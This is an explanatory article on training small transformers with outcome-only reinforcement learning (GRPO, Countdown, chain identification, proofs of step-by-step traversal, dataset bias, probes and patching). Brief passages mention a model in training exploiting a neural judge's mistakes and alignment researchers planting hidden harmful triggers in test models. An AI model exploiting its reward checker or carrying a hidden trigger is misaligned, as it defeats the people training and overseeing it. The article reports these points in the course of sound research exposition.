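# Small transformers trained with reinforcement learning as model organisms of reasoning

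## Reasoning models, outcome rewards and the idea of a model organism

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Since late 2024, AI companies have built such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model can solve hard mathematics problems by a method that nobody wrote down for it. It is difficult to find out what that method is or where it came from, because the largest of these models have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from so much text that no one knows everything that was in it.

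Some researchers therefore work with much smaller models. They train a small transformer on a puzzle, such as reaching a target number by arithmetic or following arrows through a graph, and reward it only for the right final answer. Then they examine the trained model's internals to see how it gets there. They hope the mechanisms they find also occur in larger models, much as geneticists hope that findings from fruit flies hold for other animals.

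### What a transformer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a given position and adds the result to that vector. The vector is therefore a running total, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream.

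Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. The feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Qwen2.5-3B, a model used in much of this research, has about three billion parameters and 576 attention heads. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

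A chain of thought, or trace, is the text the model writes between the question and the final answer. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it must produce a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, its attention heads can read that result at the next step and the model can continue from there. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical trace from a model trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to hit a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model lists one combination after another, marks each failure "(not 28)", and stops at 40 × 14 / 20, which it marks "(this works)".

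### Learning from the final answer alone

Nobody showed that model how to lay out its attempts. It learned from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Many experiments add a small reward for format, such as putting the answer between the required tags, but none of the reward depends on whether the steps are correct. For example, the first line of the trace that Lee and colleagues print gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, but this error does not reduce the reward because the expression at the end is correct.

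In each round of training, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem. It draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the rollouts differ. A checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the better rollouts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

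To call a rollout better or worse, the algorithm needs something to compare it with. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, which makes it expensive. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

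A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Suppose a group has eight rollouts and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero across the group, apart from rounding. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a bad step in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as a good one. The full formula also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which keeps the training stable.

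If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a problem's contribution to the update is a direction pointing from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k right answers among G rollouts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four attempts succeed, 0.43 when two do and 0.33 when one does.

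Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, about 66% provide no learning signal when the model succeeds one time in twenty, and about 96% when it succeeds one time in two hundred. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. When the team added this step to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, on top of several other changes, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%.

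With a format reward, eight wrong answers can still receive different rewards if some follow the format better than others, but the model can learn only formatting from those differences. Outcome-based training can start to improve the answers themselves only if the model already gets some right occasionally. This condition explains much of the otherwise confusing evidence about how large a model has to be.

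The exact algorithm seems to matter less, at least on small puzzles. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B. After 250 training steps, PPO scored 0.567 and GRPO 0.575, where accuracy made up nine tenths of the score and format the rest. Rejection fine-tuning differs more from both. It samples rollouts in the same way, but trains the model to imitate only those with the right answer. It discards the failures, so the model isn't trained to avoid the mistakes in them.

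### From DeepSeek-R1 to TinyZero

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) drew wide attention to the method. DeepSeek started from a base model (a model before reinforcement learning) with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions and ran GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The reward weighted accuracy and format equally. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

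The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The first version of the paper gave 71.0%, and later comparisons often repeat that figure. R1-Zero's traces grew longer throughout training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became frequent in them. The model also began to check its own work and to try other approaches when one failed. DeepSeek's R1 went through further stages, including imitation of selected examples, so R1-Zero shows more clearly what outcome rewards alone can do.

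By the end of the month, *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had applied the recipe to Countdown and multiplication, using models small enough that a reader could repeat the experiment for less than $30. On Countdown, its three-billion-parameter model learned to search through combinations and check them. On multiplication, Tom's Hardware reported, the model instead learned to split the product into easier parts using the distributive law.

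Pan and colleagues report briefly that Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, "fails to learn reasoning", while base models with three billion or more develop "sophisticated reasoning skills". The tutorial *Mini-R1* (2025) restates Pan's finding as a threshold of about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek had earlier found a similar limit at a much larger size. In its early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gain on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Pure reinforcement learning worked only at 32 billion and above, and DeepSeek advised others to use large models.

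Neither threshold holds up well if it is meant to depend on size alone. DeepSeek's own paper contains a counterexample. Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, against 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained long traces and self-reflection from a later model of the same size and kind with only 8,000 training problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such replications, lists three 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning from base models, with scores between 36.7% and 56.4%.

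Results on Countdown are just as uneven. In *Mini-R1*, an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters had learned the answer format after about 50 steps. It solved about 25% of puzzles after 100 steps and 50% after 450. Partway through training, its traces changed from rambling prose to a plain list of combinations with a verdict on each. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model half that size went from 2% to almost 100% on puzzles with three numbers and from 0% to 82% on puzzles with four. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model scored 53.5%, below the 57.7% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's accuracy fell as training went on. The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suspected a mismatch between the probabilities computed during sampling and those computed during the update. That would be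 a software fault, and the result would then be weak evidence about the model's capacity.

Silent groups can explain much of this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* initially solved three-number puzzles only 2% of the time. But its pass@32, the share of puzzles for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is right, was already 42%, so some groups contained a success that training could reinforce. On four-number puzzles the same base model had a pass@32 of zero, yet it ended at 82%, presumably because it first learned from the easier puzzles in the training mixture. DeepSeek's small models were trained on competition problems, where their early success rate was probably close to zero. On this reading, the threshold depends on both the model and the task, and an easier task or a better-prepared base model lowers it.

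It is less certain how small a model can be and still benefit from this training. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on four-number Countdown until its performance levelled off, and built its other experiments on the resulting model. This suggests that useful learning is possible at close to the size at which TinyZero failed, though the base model was newer and a plateau in performance does not show that the model had learned to search. GRPO also raised the score of *tinyzero-countdown-19m*, a model of 18.9 million parameters published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, from 31.6% to 34.4% on 250 test puzzles. That is only seven more puzzles solved, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was also prompted to give the equation straight away, so the run is little evidence of whether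 a model that small could make use of a trace.

### Two meanings of "model organism"

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that is convenient to study and similar enough to other species that findings may carry over. In research on reasoning, the term means a small, controllable model that researchers study in the hope that its mechanisms also occur in larger models. A shared architecture and training method make that hope reasonable, but they do not guarantee that the mechanisms will match, because two models can reach the same answers through different mechanisms.

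Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, use the term differently. Their model organism is a model to which they have deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to test whether their methods can detect the flaw and remove it. They know the right answer in advance because they planted the flaw. Researchers who train a model on Countdown choose the task and the reward but do not plant anything in the model, so they have to find out what the training produced.

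### Three size classes

How much researchers can find out depends heavily on the size of the model, and the models in this field fall into three classes.

Provable models are transformers of one or two layers, simplified enough that theorems can be proved about their training. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, use a single attention layer with no feed-forward part. To make the equations manageable, they also make the attention linear by leaving out the step that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. The input is a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate chains, followed by a starting point, and the model has to name the last point of the chain it starts on. The reward depends only on the final token. For this model, Ran-Milo and colleagues can prove which procedure training arrives at and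 which training data it needs for chains of any length, whereas an experiment could test only a few cases. The proofs require restrictive assumptions, including that the model can output only points of the graph. Their experiments indicate that the main effects survive when they relax the assumptions, but the theorems cover only a model that uses no language and does no arithmetic.

From-scratch models have up to about 100 million parameters and are trained only on the synthetic task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a grammar in which a letter can expand into a string and the string can contract back, so that dff, for example, becomes b. They first trained a transformer on chains of single rewrites. Then they gave it long strings and rewarded it when it wrote its steps in the required format and ended on the right letter,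 using GRPO in some runs and rejection fine-tuning in others. Because they generated all the data, they know that the model had seen no shortcuts that merge several rewrites before this rewarded training. They also know all the rules, so a program can check every step the model writes. Such control is impossible with a model trained on web text. However, large models may well get much of their reasoning from textbooks and forums, which a model trained on one grammar has never seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested their central result on a general language model with four billion parameters.

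Small pretrained models are general language models of roughly 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that researchers then train by reinforcement learning on one task. One example is Lee and colleagues' Countdown model, which is Qwen2.5-3B trained with TinyZero's code and rewards for accuracy and format. It has the same kinds of parts as much larger models, so Lee and colleagues could also search a general reasoning model of 14 billion parameters for the components they had found. The narrow training also helped them, because it made the model's traces so uniform that a program can find the exact token where the model marks an attempt as a success or failure.

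The weakness of this class is that researchers don't know what the model learned before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. For its small-scale test, it chose Qwen2-Math-7B because that model came out in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model. When a pretrained model starts checking its answers during reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether that training created the habit or brought out an existing one, and researchers still disagree about which it is.

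### Tools for looking inside

A trace shows what a model writes, which may differ from what it computes. Researchers mainly use a few techniques to study the computation.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. Lee and colleagues trained one at every layer, on 327,680 examples, to detect whether the attempt the model had just written hit the target. If a probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

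The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer and converts it to token probabilities, using the conversion that the model normally performs only at the end. The output shows which tokens are already most probable at that layer, so a researcher can track how a verdict such as "yes" or "not" develops from layer to layer. The results are often meaningless in early layers, because the vectors there are not yet in a form that suits the final conversion.

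Ablation switches off a component, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero, to see which behaviour fails. Unlike the probe and the logit lens, it provides evidence about causes. But it can understate a component's importance if another component compensates, or overstate it if the model fails only because the ablation gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

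In activation patching, a gentler method, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second and checks whether the output changes. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40, for example, the target might be 28 in the first prompt and 34 in the second. If the second run then rejects 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 as a wrong answer, the copied vector contained the target number.

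With enough tests of this kind, researchers can sometimes identify a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a computation. Ablating a component can show that it is a necessary part of the circuit. To show that the proposed circuit is complete, researchers have to disable everything outside it and check that the behaviour remains.

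## The puzzles and what makes them analysable

A puzzle suits this research if it has five properties. A program can check the final answer, which an outcome reward requires. A program can also check the steps, so researchers can tell a valid derivation from a lucky guess. Researchers can adjust the difficulty, which lets them start where the model occasionally succeeds and then test it on harder cases. They know what data the model has seen, so they can separate what it learned from the reward from what it knew before. Finally, the model cannot get the answer without first writing out intermediate steps. If it could, those steps might play no part in producing the answer, and studying them would reveal little about how the model solves the puzzle.

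Countdown, the most popular puzzle, has only some of these five properties. Chain identification comes closest to having all of them, but it is less like ordinary reasoning than Countdown is.

### Countdown

The game comes from television. Alliot (2015), in *(The Final) Countdown*, describes the original, a round of a French show that began in 1972. Contestants receive six numbers from a set of 24, which contains 1 to 10 twice each plus 25, 50, 75 and 100. Researchers mostly use three or four numbers, often between 1 and 99. The player combines them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, and must use each number exactly once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives an example with the numbers 90, 8, 20 and 50 and the target 24:

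90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 / 30 = 24

The rules vary between papers, and scores obtained under different rules are not directly comparable. In *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the player may leave numbers out, and every division must give a whole number.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, count how many ways there are to play a four-number puzzle. A move consists of choosing two of the available numbers, applying one of the four operations and putting the result back in their place. Four numbers form six pairs, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible first moves. Three numbers are then left, which form three pairs and allow 12 moves. The last two numbers form one pair and allow 4. The total is

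(6 × 4)(3 × 4)(1 × 4) = 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 search paths

Adding a fifth number multiplies the number of paths by 40, to 46,080, and adding a sixth multiplies it by 60, to about 2.8 million. These totals include only one subtraction and one division for each pair. If both orders counted, each pair would have six possible results and a four-number puzzle would have 3,888 paths. Many paths produce the same expression, because the player can do two independent calculations in either order.

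A computer can try 1,152 paths almost instantly, so researchers can find every solution to a puzzle. They can also check both whether a step's arithmetic is right and whether the target can still be reached after it. They can make the puzzles harder by adding numbers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that the general problem, with any quantity of numbers, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. That result concerns how the difficulty grows as numbers are added and does not imply that four-number puzzles are hard.

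Countdown does less well on the other two properties. The pretraining data of a small model such as Qwen2.5-3B may well include solved examples of Countdown, or of the closely related Game of 24, from the web.

It is also doubtful that a model has to write out its search. Doing so lets a model try out combinations before it commits to an answer. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the puzzle 11, 14, 40 and 97 with the target 19, which has the solution (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). A model that writes this expression straight away has to settle on a division of two differences before it produces the first token. But Qin and colleagues trained a 17-million-parameter model from scratch on correct solutions alone, without any failed attempts, and then applied GRPO. It solved about four in ten of 200 unseen puzzles at the first try. (They report both 42.5% and 82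 puzzles, which would be 41%.) The model still wrote its solution as a series of operations, not in one step, but it chose a workable first operation without writing any search. When another Countdown model lists a dozen failures before it succeeds, researchers therefore cannot assume that it needed all of them.

### Chain identification

Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorems are about a task called chain identification. The model is given a starting point and the jumbled arrows of two separate chains, each with n points, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Suppose the chains are 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4, and the starting point is 7. The model can write 1 and then 5, which is the right answer. An attempt stops as soon as the model writes the end of either chain, here 5 or 4, and the reward is 1 if that end is the right one and 0 if it isn't.

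A program can check whether each point the model writes follows from the one before, the distance to the end of the chain sets the difficulty, and the researchers generate all the data. One weakness is that there are only two possible endings, so a model that jumps around at random is right about half the time. Another is that the task requires no search, because at most one arrow leads out of each point.

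The task is attractive mainly because there is a proof that the model needs intermediate steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can immediately name the correct end for every chain, however long.

The proof compares transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, but each gate can take a majority vote over any number of signals. A few layers of such a circuit can compute whatever one transformer layer computes, if the transformer stores numbers with limited precision. A transformer that answers in one step therefore cannot solve any problem outside TC0.

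A second class, NC1, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes only a few signals. NC1 includes everything in TC0, and researchers conjecture that it also includes problems that TC0 does not.

One candidate is the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The problem is to decide whether carrying out a given list of rearrangements in order returns every object to its original place. Very simple circuits can translate any NC1 problem into this one, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the conjecture would be false.

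Ran-Milo and colleagues then show that a method for naming the ends of chains would also solve the word problem. They first translate the word problem into a question about a single path, which is whether a walk that starts at point s reaches point t. Earlier results guarantee that simple circuits can do this translation. Roughly, a computer can work through the list of rearrangements with very little memory, so each state of the computation can become a point with an arrow to the next state.

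The remaining job is to turn one path into two chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues copy the path and swap the arrows that leave t, so that each of them leads into the other copy. Take the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 with t = 2, and mark the points of the copy with a prime. After the swap, the chains are

1 → 2 → 3′ → 4′ and 1′ → 2′ → 3 → 4

A walk from 1 passes through 2, crosses into the copy and ends at 4′. A walk from 3 starts beyond 2, never crosses and ends at 4. The end of the chain therefore reveals whether the walk passed through t. (If t is the last point of the path, every walk reaches it and no swap is necessary.)

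A fixed-depth transformer that always output the correct endpoint without writing any steps would thus put the word problem in TC0, contradicting the conjecture. The argument still holds if the model first writes a fixed number of steps, so the trace must grow with the chain. With a trace as long as the chain, a single layer is enough. Attention finds the arrow that starts at the current point, and the model writes the point that the arrow leads to. Ran-Milo and colleagues' other theorems address whether training finds this method.

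The theorem guarantees only that, for some chain length, the transformer fails on at least one input. The proven loss in average reward is 1 / ((2n)! × 2(n − 1)), which would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for n = 10. A transformer could be right in one step almost every time without contradicting the theorem, and one with enough layers might solve all short chains. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular model relies on its trace.

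### Hidden trees, rewriting and brackets

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a provable model that must find a goal in a hidden tree. Each node has either k children or none, and one of the childless nodes, or leaves, is the goal. The model starts at the root. At each step it sees the name of the current node and whether that node is a branching point, a dead end or the goal, and then moves down to a child of its choice or back up. The attempt ends without reward if the model tries to go up from the root or down from a leaf, or repeats a move from the same node. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. A program can check every move, and a deeper tree makes the task harder. As in chain identification, the model cannot answer in one step, but here the reason is that the tree is not in the prompt. The model lacks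 information, so extra computation would not help. This makes the task more like exploring an unfamiliar website than solving a mathematics problem, where the question contains everything the solver needs.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewrite grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters. No two expansions are the same, so a string that matches one can contract to only one letter. To make a problem, the researchers start from a letter and expand it repeatedly. The model has to contract the resulting string back to that letter, and for each step it writes the old string, the action and the new string. The whole solution must fit in 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution by single rewrites fits. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each further level up to difficulty 5 adds another step, so the model needs shortcuts that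 merge several rewrites.

The weak point of the grammar is its reward, which does not depend on whether the grammar permits the rewrites. The checker tests only the format, the final letter, and whether each step begins with the string that ended the previous one. A model could therefore pass by inventing a single rewrite from the whole string to the target letter, although the researchers can count invalid rewrites afterwards.

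Abdulsalam and colleagues replaced the strings with logic circuits for their experiment with a pretrained model of four billion parameters. The model simplifies each circuit by removing one gate per step. Because a pretrained model may already have learned the standard simplifications from its training text, they gave the gates meaningless names and taught the model what each gate does through worked examples of single removals. This restores some control over what the model has learned beforehand, but not as much as training from scratch.

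*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) uses Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets. Each string describes one or more trees, in which a pair of brackets is the child of the pair immediately around it. One task is to write the opening brackets on the path to the deepest pair. The other is to write the opening brackets of the largest group of siblings that are all empty. For the string `({()}){{}()}`, the answers are `({(` and `{(`. Each step of the trace deletes something that cannot belong to the answer, so a program can check it. The tasks don't meet the requirement that the model be unable to answer in one step, because models of about one million parameters, trained from scratch, answer almost perfectly without a trace when the strings are like those in training. The trace helps mainly with unfamiliar depths and group sizes. Valle and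 Reid trained their models to imitate correct traces, without reinforcement learning, so their experiments can help explain what a trace is useful for but not how an outcome reward produces one.

### Biased Countdown datasets

A suitable puzzle can still give misleading results if some kinds of example are overrepresented. The usual way to make a Countdown dataset is to combine random numbers with random operations and use the result as the target if it is a whole number from 1 to 99. Simon Park, Simran Kaur and Sanjeev Arora show in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that this procedure heavily favours puzzles with additive solutions.

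Part of the bias arises because the generator can produce some patterns in more ways than others. Four numbers can be added in 4! = 24 orders, and there are five ways to place the brackets, so the generator can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways. It can produce A / (B − C / D) in only one way, because any change of order or brackets gives a different calculation.

The filter adds a larger bias. There are 9,801 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. Of these, 4,851 have a sum of at most 99, but only 473 have a product of at most 99, and 473 give a whole number when the first is divided by the second. Park, Kaur and Arora accordingly estimate that about 50% of additions and subtractions pass the filter, compared with about 5% of multiplications and divisions. A multiplication or division is therefore about a tenth as likely as an addition or subtraction to appear in the final dataset.

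Much of the later research uses or imitates the TinyZero dataset. If algebraically equivalent expressions, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B), count as one pattern, there are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. Of these 114 patterns, 18 solved none of the puzzles in a sample of 10,000 from the training set, and 36 solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles. Almost half of the dataset was three-number puzzles. A model could do well on such a test with little more than sums and differences, and its average score would not reveal that it couldn't use the other patterns. When Park, Kaur and Arora trained Qwen2.5-3B on this data, its accuracy rose smoothly, but it did not learn to use most of the four-number patterns reliably.

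Two other public generators also wrongly discard any expression with a fraction as an intermediate result. This removes puzzles such as 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) = 24, where the bracket comes to 1/3. People find these puzzles very difficult, which would make them a particularly useful test.

Park, Kaur and Arora corrected this by choosing the pattern first and the numbers afterwards. For each of the 114 patterns, they drew random numbers from 1 to 99 and kept the puzzle if the result was a whole number in the same range. They stopped when they had 4,000 different puzzles or had tried 10 million combinations. Fifteen patterns produced fewer than 4,000, and A × B × C × D produced only 188, since few products of four numbers stay below 100. They set aside ten puzzles per pattern for testing and had 418,619 left for training.

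This makes the patterns nearly equally common in the data, but it does not determine which pattern the model will use, because many puzzles have more than one solution. For example, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as either 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 or 4 × (3 + 2 / 2). Researchers therefore have to examine the expressions a model writes, as well as the puzzles it solves, to find out which patterns it has learned.

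## How rewarding only the answer can produce step-by-step traversal

The obvious way to solve chain identification is to follow the arrows one at a time, but the reward depends only on which end the model reaches. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training on this reward still leads their one-layer transformer to follow the arrows, provided that enough training examples start close to the end of a chain. If none do, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with chain length.

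### Many procedures earn the same reward

Take the chains 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4 again, with the model at 7. A forward step follows the arrow from 7 to 1. A backward step goes against the arrow from 3 to 7, taking the model to 3. A switch step goes to any point on the other chain. A chain traversal is an attempt made up only of forward steps.

One attention layer can do this with two tables of numbers. The attention matrix A sets how much weight the current point gives to each arrow in the prompt. The value matrix V sets how much each arrow adds to the score of each possible next token. The score of a token k is

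score(k) = Σ A(current point, arrow) × V(arrow, k), summed over the arrows in the prompt

For the model to walk the chain, A must have a large entry wherever an arrow starts at the current point, and V must have a positive entry for the point the arrow leads to. All other entries can be zero. At 7, the layer then attends only to 7 → 1, which raises only the score of 1. The vocabulary has 72 tokens, eight for the points and 64 for the possible arrows. If 1 has a score of 10 and the other 71 tokens have 0, the model writes 1 with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 71), or about 99.7%.

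To analyse training, Ran-Milo and colleagues fix V so that each arrow adds equally to the scores of both its endpoints. They also start A in a symmetric state, which leaves three distinct weights: α on the arrow leaving the current point, β on the arrow arriving there, and γ on every other arrow. A high α favours forward steps, and a high β favours backward steps. The current point touches both arrows and would often outscore its neighbours, so the researchers prevent the model from repeating it.

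A model can earn high reward without a high α and a low β. Suppose that β exceeds α by 2.2 and that both are far above γ. The model then steps backward about nine times as often as forward, because e^2.2 ≈ 9, and almost never leaves its chain. At the first point of the chain it can only go forward. Starting from 7, it needs about 200 moves on average to reach 5, whereas step-by-step traversal needs two. But it does reach 5, and the reward does not depend on the number of moves. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a policy (a model's rule for choosing its next token) that wanders like this can come arbitrarily close to full reward while its attempts grow arbitrarily long. So if training reliably produces traversal, the reason has to lie in how training changes α, β and γ, not in the reward alone.

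### With and without easy examples

Let each chain have n points, and call an example easy if it starts within s steps of the end, where s stays the same however long the chains are. Suppose that a share c of the training examples is easy and that all the others start more than some fixed fraction a of the chain's length from the end. For any small ε, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that there is a training time

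t = O(n² / (cε²))

at which each step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. The O means that the formula holds up to a constant factor, which here depends on s, a and the starting model. Doubling the length of the chains quadruples the bound, and halving the share of easy examples doubles it. The result holds for every starting point, including distances that never occurred in training.

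This guarantee applies to each step, so errors accumulate over a long walk. With ε = 0.01, a 20-step walk has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of taking only forward steps. To keep whole walks reliable as chains grow, ε must shrink roughly as 1/n. The bound then grows as n⁴/c, which is much faster than n² but still far from exponential.

The theorem also excludes examples of middling difficulty, though one would expect them to help. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of their proof, and in their experiments training succeeds with these examples included.

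Now suppose that no training example starts within an steps of the end. Then there is a constant κ > 0, which does not depend on n, such that

TV(policy at time t, policy at the start) < ε for every t < ε²e^(κn)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of attempts. If it is below 0.01, the probability of any kind of attempt has changed by less than one percentage point. Each additional point in the chains multiplies the length of this period of little change by e^κ.

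### Why short walks teach and long ones do not

Both proofs divide attempts by whether they contain a long jump, a move that changes the distance to the end by at least two. Let h be the probability that an attempt contains one, and let S_NL be the probability of ending on the right chain if it does not. The overall probability of success is

S = (1 − h) S_NL + h/2

The 1/2 comes from symmetry. Each point has a counterpart on the other chain at the same distance from the end, and a long jump is equally likely to land on either. A walk from one point reaches the correct end exactly as often as a walk from its counterpart reaches the wrong end. After a long jump, the model therefore has a 1/2 chance of answering correctly, whatever steps it takes next.

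As a hypothetical example, suppose the model has a 10% chance of making a stray jump at each step and otherwise goes forward. Then 0.9² = 81% of 2-step walks stay on track, but only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of 20-step walks do. If walks that stray still end in the right answer half the time, the short walks succeed about 90% of the time and the long ones about 56%, not far above chance.

At a 10% jump rate, the long walks would still provide a useful signal, but a model near the start of training may stray much more often. If half its steps are stray jumps, a quarter of the 2-step walks stay on track, compared with about one in a million of the 20-step walks. Lowering the jump rate from 50% to 49% then raises success on the short walks from 62.5% to 63.0%, but raises it on the long walks by only about 0.00002 percentage points. Training relies on such differences, so the long walks provide almost no signal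 at this stage.

In this failure, the rewards within a group vary, but they give almost no information about whether the model followed the arrows. A lost walk still ends at the right point half the time, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would have identical rewards. This differs from the failure in which every rollout in a group gets the same reward.

Near the end of a chain, by contrast, avoiding a long jump clearly helps. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that success on easy examples rises with α and falls with β and γ, so training increases forward steps at the expense of the others. A model that steps backward has more chances to make a stray jump before it finishes, so training reduces backward steps even though the reward doesn't penalize length.

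The model generalises from short walks to long ones because the same three numbers determine its behaviour at every point. This is less surprising than it may sound, since the symmetry of the set-up largely prevents the model from learning a rule that works only near the end.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems cover a model simplified enough to allow proofs. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested how much the results depend on those simplifications by training one-layer transformers without most of them.

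| Assumption in the proofs | In the one-layer experiments |
|---|---|
| A single layer with linear attention | Kept |
| A fixed value matrix, with training only of the attention matrix | Dropped |
| Output of points only, and never the current point again | Dropped |
| Infinitely small updates with exact average gradients | Dropped |
| A starting state that treats all points alike | Dropped |
| An initial preference for forward over backward steps | Dropped in effect |
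| A real chance of switching chains at the start | Still true |

The proofs require the starting model to step forward more often than backward by a margin ζ that does not shrink as the chains grow. Ran-Milo and colleagues call this preference weak, which is accurate for short chains but not for long ones. A model choosing at random among 1,000 points would pick the right next one 0.1% of the time, so if ζ is 5%, the model already has a good part of the skill, and training amplifies it. The proofs also require a real chance of switching, which rules out models that begin close to a finished solution. For those models, it would make little sense to ask which procedure training selects.

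In the experiments, both matrices started from random numbers so close to zero that every token was almost equally likely. This removes the forward preference, though only for chains of at most 12 points. With starting points spread over the whole chain, the trained models answered 100% of test examples correctly for chains of 4 and 8 points, and 99.3% for chains of 12. They reached the correct answer by pure traversal in 100%, 99.3% and 94.2% of cases, respectively, so about one attempt in twenty on the 12-point chains reached it another way.

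A model trained only on examples that started at most four steps from the end of 12-point chains solved every test example by traversal, including those that needed 11 steps. Training on these easy cases alone worked better than training on the full range that the test covered.

### Experiments with language models

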